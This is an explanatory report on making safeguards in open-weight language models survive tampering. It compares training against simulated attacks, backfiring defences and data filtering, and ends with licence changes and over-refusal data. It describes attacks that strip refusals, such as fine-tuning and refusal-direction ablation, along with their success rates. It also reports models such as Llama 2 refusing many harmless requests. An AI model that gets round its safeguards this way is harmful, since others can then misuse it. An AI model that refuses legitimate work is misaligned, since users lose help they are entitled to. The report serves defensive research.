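A developer who can't count on licence terms to prevent misuse has to build the protection into the weights. By the end of 2023 researchers had shown that a hundred training examples could undo ordinary refusal training, and since 2024 several groups have tried to make safeguards that survive such tampering. Some continue training a finished model until fine-tuning it for harm either works badly or ruins the model. Others keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Data filtering has lasted much longer in tests, but it suits only narrow technical subjects, and a paper from October 2026 disputes how much protection it adds.

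### Durable refusals and durable ignorance

People often confuse two meanings of "tamper-resistant". A model with durable refusals has the knowledge to answer a harmful request but still declines after someone has fine-tuned it. A model with durable ignorance may well respond, but it answers incorrectly because it lacks the knowledge, and further training adds that knowledge only slowly.

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge even after fine-tuning could hold back someone who wants to grow a pathogen. It would not hinder a fraudster, because a scam letter takes no special knowledge, so only refusals that survive fine-tuning would help against fraud. The same is true of most uses that ethical licences forbid, such as harassment and impersonation. Cybersecurity is harder to place because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open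 question whether filtering can work there.

Researchers also test refusal and ignorance differently. They measure refusals by sending harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. They measure ignorance mostly with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A score near 25% suggests that a model lacks the background knowledge, but a high score doesn't prove that it could help someone build a weapon.

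### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first give the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to be robust. Then they repeatedly attack the model during training, each time adjusting its weights so that the attack would have worked less well. The idea comes from meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly, but TAR aims to make harmful tasks slow to learn.

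Training looks for the weights that make this expression as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}} \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}\big(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}}\big) \right] \; + \; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}} \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}\big(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}\big)$$

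- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the collection of simulated attacks, and $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ is the set of weights that results when one of them changes $\theta$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attacks drawn at random from the collection.
- $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is text on the harmful subject, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$, the tamper-resistance loss, is low if the attacked model is still safe on that text.
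- $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is ordinary text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is low if the model still handles it well.
- $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}$ are fixed numbers that set how much safety and usefulness count.

The expression therefore measures safety using the model's weights after an attack, and usefulness using the weights before it. The usefulness score combines the model's error in predicting the next word with the distance between its internal activity on ordinary text and that of the model before this stage of training. Including this distance discourages changes to anything unrelated to the harmful subject.

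In the biology experiment, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of text on hazardous biology and picks a simulated attack at random.
2. It runs the attack on a temporary copy of the model, fine-tuning the copy for 64 steps. In each step it adjusts the weights once, after processing a small batch of examples.
3. It computes the tamper-resistance loss of the attacked copy and works out which change to the copy's weights would lower it. If the round includes several attacks, it averages these changes.
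4. It draws a batch of ordinary text and works out which change to the original weights would best preserve performance on it.
5. It multiplies the two changes by their $\lambda$ values, adds them together, applies a small fraction of the total to the original weights and discards the copies.

The last step takes the change calculated to help the attacked copy and applies it to the original model. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible for a model of this size. Tamirisa and colleagues instead use an approximation that treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

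They ran 750 such rounds and gave safety four times the weight of usefulness for biology and cybersecurity, and three times for chemistry. The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a lot. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error shot up in the attacker's first few steps and then fell again, so this would barely have hindered a patient attacker. They switched to a loss that rewards the attacked model for spreading its guesses about the next word as evenly as it can, and this eventually held for all 64 steps.

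Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives scores on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%, and on a general knowledge test that excludes the related subjects.

| Subject | WMDP, original model | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | WMDP, best other defence after attacks | General knowledge, original and TAR |
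|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Earlier defences lost most of their effect, while models protected by TAR still scored near chance. TAR also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose users can choose another free model. Some attacks succeeded despite the near-chance average, mostly ones unlike the attacks used in training.

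In its inventors' own tests, TAR showed promise at keeping knowledge out of a model but did much worse at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with the TAR model and 72.5% with ordinary Llama 3. (The TAR figure comes from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%.) The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

Other teams have been less impressed with TAR. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left it out of their comparisons in *Deep Ignorance* because it was expensive and delicate to train, and two earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. The hardened Llama 3 models in TamperBench also did little better than ordinary ones. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands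 of harmful examples, but the best of these defences last "only around several hundred steps" when someone else attacks them. Defences that last longer tend to have removed much of the model's knowledge and fluency.

### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

SEAM, a method from 2025, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Each step of fine-tuning uses a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter the model's error fastest. SEAM's training computes one gradient for harmful answers and another for harmless ones, and adjusts the weights until the two point in opposite directions. If someone fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers, each step also makes its harmless answers worse, leaving the attacker with a compliant but useless model. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals.

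This only deters people who fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) pointed out that a model with either defence still has the knowledge from its main training run, so an attacker may need only a way to access it. They tried two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One edits out the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024, and the other interferes with how the model's reply begins. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers before and after the edit.

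| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, then 85% | 2%, then 73% | 5%, then 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, then 97% | 0%, then 96% | 4%, then 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, then 97% | 1%, then 93% | 29%, then 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against the edit. TAR seems to have given some, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. A second table, which is supposed to cover the same search, gives 68% for AdvBench and 77% for HarmBench, and a separate experiment on BeaverTails gives 83%. The TAR model was also much less capable, scoring 47.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 63.0% for the SEAM model. The attack on replies was much weaker at this size and raised most rates by less than ten points.

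The rates in the table are high partly because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With 20 versions picked at random, the edit reached about 60% of the full rate on average, and with ten versions chosen in advance using other questions, it reached about 85%. A language model judged which answers were harmful. The researchers also trained the defences themselves, and for TAR they used shorter simulated attacks than its inventors had. Most importantly, they tested only refusals. Their results confirm that TAR and SEAM don't make refusals durable, but provide little evidence about TAR's better results on WMDP.

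Kuo and colleagues proposed a remedy that follows TAR's approach by simulating the edit during training. On a small Gemma model, it cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On the Llama model, combining the remedy with TAR still left success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for the edit. Kuo and colleagues conclude that defences of this type will remain vulnerable to simple attacks as long as the harmful knowledge remains in the weights.

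### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens if a model never gets that knowledge. A filter for training data has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, so it must use little computing per document. Theirs has two stages. The first checks each document for keywords that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these keywords and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checks the rest and removes those that look hazardous. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and a full filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors.

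The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the model with the strongest filter, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. For a third model, they used the same filter in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The models are weak by commercial standards because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of WMDP's biology questions.

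The team also had to fix the test, because someone who knows no biology can score 46% on those questions by always picking the longest answer. They dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version.

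The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents themselves, going through the whole collection twice. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the largest of its kind the team could find in work on models of at least a billion parameters. The filtered models resisted it substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Models with circuit breaking also lost their protection quickly when the team fine-tuned them on harmless encyclopedia articles, whereas the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own notes would therefore be unlikely to weaken this safeguard by accident.

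Unlike TAR, filtering did not noticeably weaken the models outside biology. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect. Both filters also removed many harmless documents. The models had not been trained for conversation and so had not learned to refuse requests, which means the experiment tested only the effect of missing knowledge.

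The team also added false information about hazardous biology to the training data, expecting this to protect the model further. The false documents gave no extra protection and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### When the prompt supplies what is missing

Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the supplied text, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

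How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues think the model would add little for someone who can find the right paper, because that person could just read it. But human experts find and use technical sources better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model with a search tool but no knowledge of the subject does as well on complicated work as a model that has that knowledge.

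Filtering also works badly for behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Other researchers have trained models on data without toxic or harmful text, and O'Brien and colleagues found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than ordinary ones. They suggest that a model learns a specific scientific fact from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, whereas rudeness or willingness to help a criminal can arise from almost any text. Some exposure to harmful text may even make it easier to train a model not to produce it.

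### Whether removal guarantees resistance

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot certify a model as hard to corrupt, and therefore safe to release, just by proving that it contains no information about a subject. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero if the weights reveal nothing about the removed data. They argue that two models can both meet this standard and still learn at very different speeds.

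One example is a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. The harmful task is to reproduce the input, which requires *a* × *b* = 1. The output is always zero if *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and also if both weights are 0, so someone who only looked at the outputs would consider the two models equally safe. But a single training step can raise *a* to 1 in the first model, which then does the task perfectly. In the second, training never starts, because a small change to either weight alone leaves the output at zero.

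One can also rewrite part of a large model's weights so that every output stays the same but fine-tuning goes faster or slower. This takes one quick pass over the weights and no data. Rosati and colleagues applied this to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strongest filter. They fine-tuned each for 293 steps on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and held back 100 for testing.

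| Model | Form of the weights | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | rewritten to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | rewritten to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

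The released filtered model learned more slowly than the released unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would expect. After its weights were rewritten, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model had. Rewriting could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any data. Rosati and colleagues conclude at one point that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is only an artefact of how the weights were written.

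The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers never tested an unfiltered model rewritten to learn quickly, so they can't say whether filtering still slows down an attacker who uses the fastest-learning version of each model. On the held-back questions, the sped-up filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered model as released, but that gap could be chance, with 100 questions and three runs per model. The attack also lasted 293 steps instead of the original 10,000, and it trained on exam questions instead of scientific documents. The questions came from the full set, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as guessable, so some of the improvement may come from skill at multiple choice.

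The mathematical argument is better supported, and the paper's discussion section presents it more cautiously, as a limit on certification, acknowledging that filtering and similar methods may still slow an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues had not claimed a guarantee, and had warned that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist. The new paper adds a preparatory step that requires few resources and that future tests of filtered models will have to include. It appeared only in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the experiment.

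### What a number of steps means in money and time

A fine-tuning step is a small unit of work, so 10,000 steps is a smaller attack than it sounds. In the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, each step covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly six seconds per step. Assuming each processor rents for three dollars an hour, it would cost about 100 dollars. At the same speed, an attack of 500 steps, the usual length in the TAR tests, would take 50 minutes. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

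The full attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's original training. An attacker who could afford a large part of that training could make a model without any safeguards, and Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers. Nobody has tested these models against the wide range of attack budgets between that extreme and 100 dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a weak obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding the data. Creating WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than 200,000 dollars, and the team suggests that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good training material on a hazardous subject. Material on a real weapon would probably be harder to assemble than material on a harmless stand-in. Casper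 and colleagues, who include several of the same people, say it is unclear whether the difficulty of finding data would hinder an attacker.

Removing refusals doesn't face even that obstacle, because harmful questions and compliant answers are easy to write and collections of them are public. The number of steps also measures only the work of the first person to remove the safeguard, since others can download the modified model.

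### OpenAI's worst-case tests

In 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI attacked the model itself to estimate how dangerous it would become in the hands of a rich and skilled attacker, which a step count can't show. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a finished model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

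The team first trained the model with rewards for compliance, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% and left its other abilities largely intact. OpenAI's latest safety training therefore did not withstand fine-tuning by the company's own engineers. The researchers then used OpenAI's best internal training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser for the biology work and 264 practice challenges for the hacking.

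Fine-tuning improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The release version scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even with extra training on that task. The gains in hacking were slight and within the margin of error. The original model had never refused hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early. Every model the team tested in simulated networks failed completely unless it got hints. These results are for models from mid-2025, and newer models are much better at this kind of work.

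OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 on average. It never beat o3 at hacking.

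OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though on most tests at least one of the others was already close to the release version. On the SecureBio tests, the altered gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little risk.

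Wallace and colleagues reached that conclusion, and it contributed to the decision to release the model. They acknowledge that they may have missed the worst case, because their training data was limited, their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Like Bengio and colleagues, they warn that small increases in risk could add up to the "High" level over a series of releases. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, and it published neither the altered weights nor the full method. Keeping them private is sensible given the risk of misuse, but it means outsiders can't fully check the work.

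One finding seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it involves much weaker filtering. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but did not reduce it for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini. Halving the text still leaves plenty of documents to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their keywords caught. Casper and colleagues infer that the details of the filter matter, but note that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly.

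Among the leading open-weight models of 2025, Casper and colleagues could find reports of the developer testing its own model with fine-tuning attacks before release only for gpt-oss. Most developers published tests of the version they released, which may show how often it refuses but not what it could do after someone trains the refusals away.

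## 2025 to 2026: competition and the move to licences without use restrictions

Between January 2025 and August 2026, three of the best-known developers that had put use restrictions on open models released new models without them. DeepSeek moved to the MIT licence, and Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0. These changes are the best evidence that products without ethical provisions can displace products with them, but they concern only licences. Meta still trains its open model to refuse harmful requests. Over the same period, other developers were adding commercial conditions to their licences.

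### Who changed licence, and the reasons they gave

DeepSeek used to license its weights under terms adapted from OpenRAIL. In an FAQ on that licence, it told developers they could use the models for any lawful commercial purpose without paying or registering. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, with code and weights under the MIT licence. In a press release translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the company explained that non-standard licences "may increase the cognitive burden on developers". TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025) gives the same reason.

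DeepSeek has continued to release its main models under the MIT licence. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that the V4 previews use it, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists it for the finished version. DeepSeek's own licence covered V2 and the original V3 but not R1, although Chae and colleagues describe it as still covering all the company's models except the distilled ones (small models trained on a larger model's output).

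Google gave similar reasons in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. In *Gemma 4* (2026), the company promised developers autonomy, control and clarity, including the freedom to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, credited feedback from developers but did not specify which terms they had complained about.

Meta used to make its use policy binding by writing it into the licence, as in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. Its next family of open models began in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released under Apache 2.0 (*Muse Glimmer Model Card*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the US and its allies should lead in open-source AI (quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*). That goal is a reason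 to publish weights, but it does not explain why Meta chose Apache 2.0 over the Llama licence.

Meta did have a competitive reason to change the Llama licence. In April 2025 Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps dated notes on unusual licences, called it a growing liability for Meta. He wrote that developers now had good alternatives and that the licence was "just limiting enough" to make them choose one of those instead. One alternative he named, Gemma 3, also had use restrictions, so he cannot have been objecting only to those.

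Other developers made their licences stricter to protect their income. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, but required very large commercial products to display the model's name. A year later it gave K3 its own licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires a company that sells access to the model to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars over 12 months. The only limit on how people use the model is that they must obey the law. The French developer Mistral set a stricter condition for its coding model Devstral 2, denying all rights to companies with more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model, according to the technology site BestHub.

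Some developers publish a usage policy even when they release a model under a permissive licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the model cards or licences, so most downloaders are unlikely to see it.

| Date | Model | Licence | Forbidden uses in the licence | Commercial conditions | Source |
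|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 | Meta's own | Yes | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Meta |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek's own | Yes | None | DeepSeek |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | No | None | DeepSeek |
| July 2025 | Qwen models of that month | Apache 2.0 | No | None | Willison |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai | MIT | No | None | Willison |
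| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | No | Large products must show the name | Willison |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | No | None | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | EmbeddingGemma | Google's own | Yes | None | Willison |
| December 2025 | Devstral 2 | Modified MIT | No | No rights above 20 million dollars in monthly revenue | Willison |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No | None | Google |
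| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 previews | MIT | No | None | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI's own | Only unlawful use | Agreement for large hosts; large products must show the name | Moonshot AI |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | No | None | Meta |

Google and Meta had to compete with the licence terms of Qwen, GLM and gpt-oss, although those terms did not become less restrictive in this period. Willison judged in July 2025 that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese laboratories, and Kimi K2 was the only one of that month's releases with an unusual licence.

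### How a small burden can decide the choice

A company's lawyers can read the MIT licence once and then approve every model that uses it. They have to read each custom licence separately, and may be unsure what its clauses cover. A ban on medical advice, for example, might or might not apply to a chatbot that reminds patients to take their pills. DeepSeek's FAQ suggests that developers were confused about more than the forbidden uses. Five of its seven questions are about commercial use, fees, registration, notices and whether derivatives have to be open, even though the old licence already allowed free commercial use.

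Refusals cause a different problem, which recurs whenever a model declines a legitimate request. A novelist doesn't get the scene they asked for, or a security engineer has to rephrase a question about malicious software.

These costs matter more when switching is easy. Programs that run open models commonly accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a developer can often switch by changing the model name and server address. Google arranged for more than a dozen common tools to support Gemma 4 from the day of its release. On the day Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, seven companies were selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot AI's own price.

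As an illustration, suppose that a company is choosing between two equally capable models, A and B. Model A has a custom licence with use restrictions, and model B uses MIT. Model A wrongly refuses 2% of the company's legitimate requests and model B refuses 0.5%. All the figures here are invented. The company does better with B if

$$L + N \cdot c \cdot (r_A - r_B) > p \cdot D$$

- $L$ is the extra cost of legal review for A, here 6,000 dollars.
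- $N$ is the number of requests a year, here 1.2 million.
- $c$ is the cost of handling a wrong refusal, here 50 cents.
- $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rates of wrong refusal.
- $p$ is how much A's safeguards reduce the yearly chance of a damaging incident, such as a chatbot abusing a customer.
- $D$ is what such an incident would cost the company.

The left side is 6,000 + 9,000 = 15,000 dollars in the first year. For an internal tool that no customer sees, $p$ may be close to zero, so the company picks B. For a public chatbot, if the safeguards prevent a 2% chance of an incident that costs a million dollars, the right side is 20,000 dollars, so the company picks A.

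The formula leaves out harm to strangers. If model B makes it easier for someone else to write scam letters, the company doesn't bear that harm, so its best choice can still be bad for society as a whole. The example also assumes that the models are equally good, so small burdens decide the choice. If model A's better answers saved the company 50,000 dollars a year, neither the licence nor the refusals would matter much.

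### Two formal models

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety when $n$ teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's progress by the same amount. The winner's system works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity.

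Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\delta$ raises its chance of winning by $\delta/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $s \cdot e$ to it. But the cut also adds $\delta$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when $s \cdot e/\mu = 1/n$, so all teams settle on

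$$s^* = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{n \cdot e}\right)$$

When $\mu = 1$ and enmity is full ($e = 1$), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five.

The result changes if everyone's capability is public. The second-best team can then overtake the leader only by cutting its safety below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's safety and $\Delta$ its lead in capability. This is worth doing only if $s - \Delta$ is greater than $(1 - e)s$, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. With the same numbers as before, the leader's average safety is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Both are lower than when the teams knew nothing, so knowing how close the race is makes it more dangerous.

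These results assume that there is a single winner and that safety always slows a team down. Neither assumption fits open models well, because many of them coexist and a list of forbidden uses doesn't slow training, although it may put off adopters. Real developers also have less reason for restraint than the teams in the model, who suffer from the disaster themselves, because the victims of a scam are usually people the developer doesn't know. The model leaves out customers, such as banks, that might pay extra for safety. The role of $\mu$ does carry over. When skill varies widely, cutting safety rarely changes who wins, so teams have less reason to cut it. Use restrictions should likewise be hardest to keep when competing models are about equally good.

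*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, examines safety rules along the AI supply chain. It considers a general-purpose developer that builds a model with some level of performance and safety, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use. The two share the revenue in proportions agreed beforehand. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both, with strict penalties for falling short.

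They found that a weak rule for specialists alone can make the product less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a rule the developer would contribute four units of safety and the specialist two. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to have at least five, the developer can cut its contribution to two, knowing that the specialist will have to add three to comply. The product then has five units instead of six. But suitable rules for both could leave both better off, because each could rely on the other to do its part.

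The backfiring result applies better to legislation than to licences. It requires the players to have some reason to invest in safety without a rule, the developer to move first, and the specialist to obey the rule. Use restrictions resemble a rule for specialists alone, since they place duties on whoever adapts or uses the AI model, so by analogy developers might rely on their licence and neglect refusal training. But the audits of licence drift found that many specialists never receive the terms, and a developer has little reason to count on a rule that nobody enforces.

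### What download figures reveal

In the available counts, use restrictions are more common among popular models than among models in general, whereas they should be rarer if they drove users away. McDuff and colleagues found them on 12.1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in 2025. Of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined, 106 had a use policy, or about 25% of those with an explicit licence.

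The two studies used somewhat different definitions, so the gap is only approximate. Llama and Gemma made up much of the restricted group, and people downloaded them because Meta and Google had made good models, not because of the restrictions. But the restrictions evidently did not prevent the models from succeeding. By the time Google dropped its restrictions, developers had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants. Gemma's users included public projects in Ukraine and India.

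Chae and colleagues also compared downloads with the number of safety-related terms in each model's documentation. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, so there is no sign that developers lose or gain downloads by writing about safety. However, counting words is a crude measure, and a study of the top 500 models misses those that failed to become popular.

Permissive licences are more common. Of the 500 models, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT. Qwen accounted for 19.2% of the list, almost all of it under Apache. But Qwen's models were also among the best available, and Llama 4, which still had a restrictive licence, had fallen short of expectations, as Özcan and colleagues note. A developer who moved from Llama to Qwen in 2025 got both a better model and a simpler licence, so it is impossible to tell from download counts which of the two mattered.

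Some customers prefer licences that restrict use. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, favours highly open models with a "license which does not allow unethical usage". This preference could affect public purchasing, although nobody has measured how many buyers share it.

### What safeguards cost in performance

Refusal training makes a model decline some requests, but it seems to do little harm to the model's abilities. Llama 2 and gpt-oss did about as well on other tasks after researchers had trained their refusals away.

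Llama 2 refused too many harmless requests. For *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with Meta's default system prompt and 14% without it. The questions were designed to mislead models, so a typical user would see a much lower rate, but a programmer who met this behaviour had good reason to try another model.

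Some of these refusals of harmless questions came from poor training and were avoidable. In the same test, GPT-4 refused far fewer of the harmless questions and still declined almost all of the 200 unsafe ones. Meta said in 2024 that it had substantially reduced false refusals in Llama 3. Competition can therefore push developers to make refusals more accurate as well as to remove them. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists both refusal of harmful requests and "calibrated responses to borderline prompts". Verdict reports that Meta also assessed Muse Glimmer for open-weight release under its own safety framework.

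There is still some trade-off between safety and usefulness. *OR-Bench* (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, tested models from several developers and found that those that refused more harmful requests generally also refused more harmless ones. Some safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning reduce usefulness much more. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, weakened the model's general knowledge. A developer facing close competition could use data filtering and ordinary refusal training and stay competitive, but would probably lose users if it adopted TAR.

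### How far open models lag behind

Özcan and colleagues report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In October 2025 Epoch estimated the average lag at around three months, using a combined index of many tests. When DeepSeek released the V4 previews in April 2026, it said they were "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*.

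These figures suggest that the best open models stay within a year of the best closed ones, and sometimes come much closer. They don't form a trend, because the first covers separate tests, the second is an average over several years, and the third is one company's view of its own product against that month's closed models.

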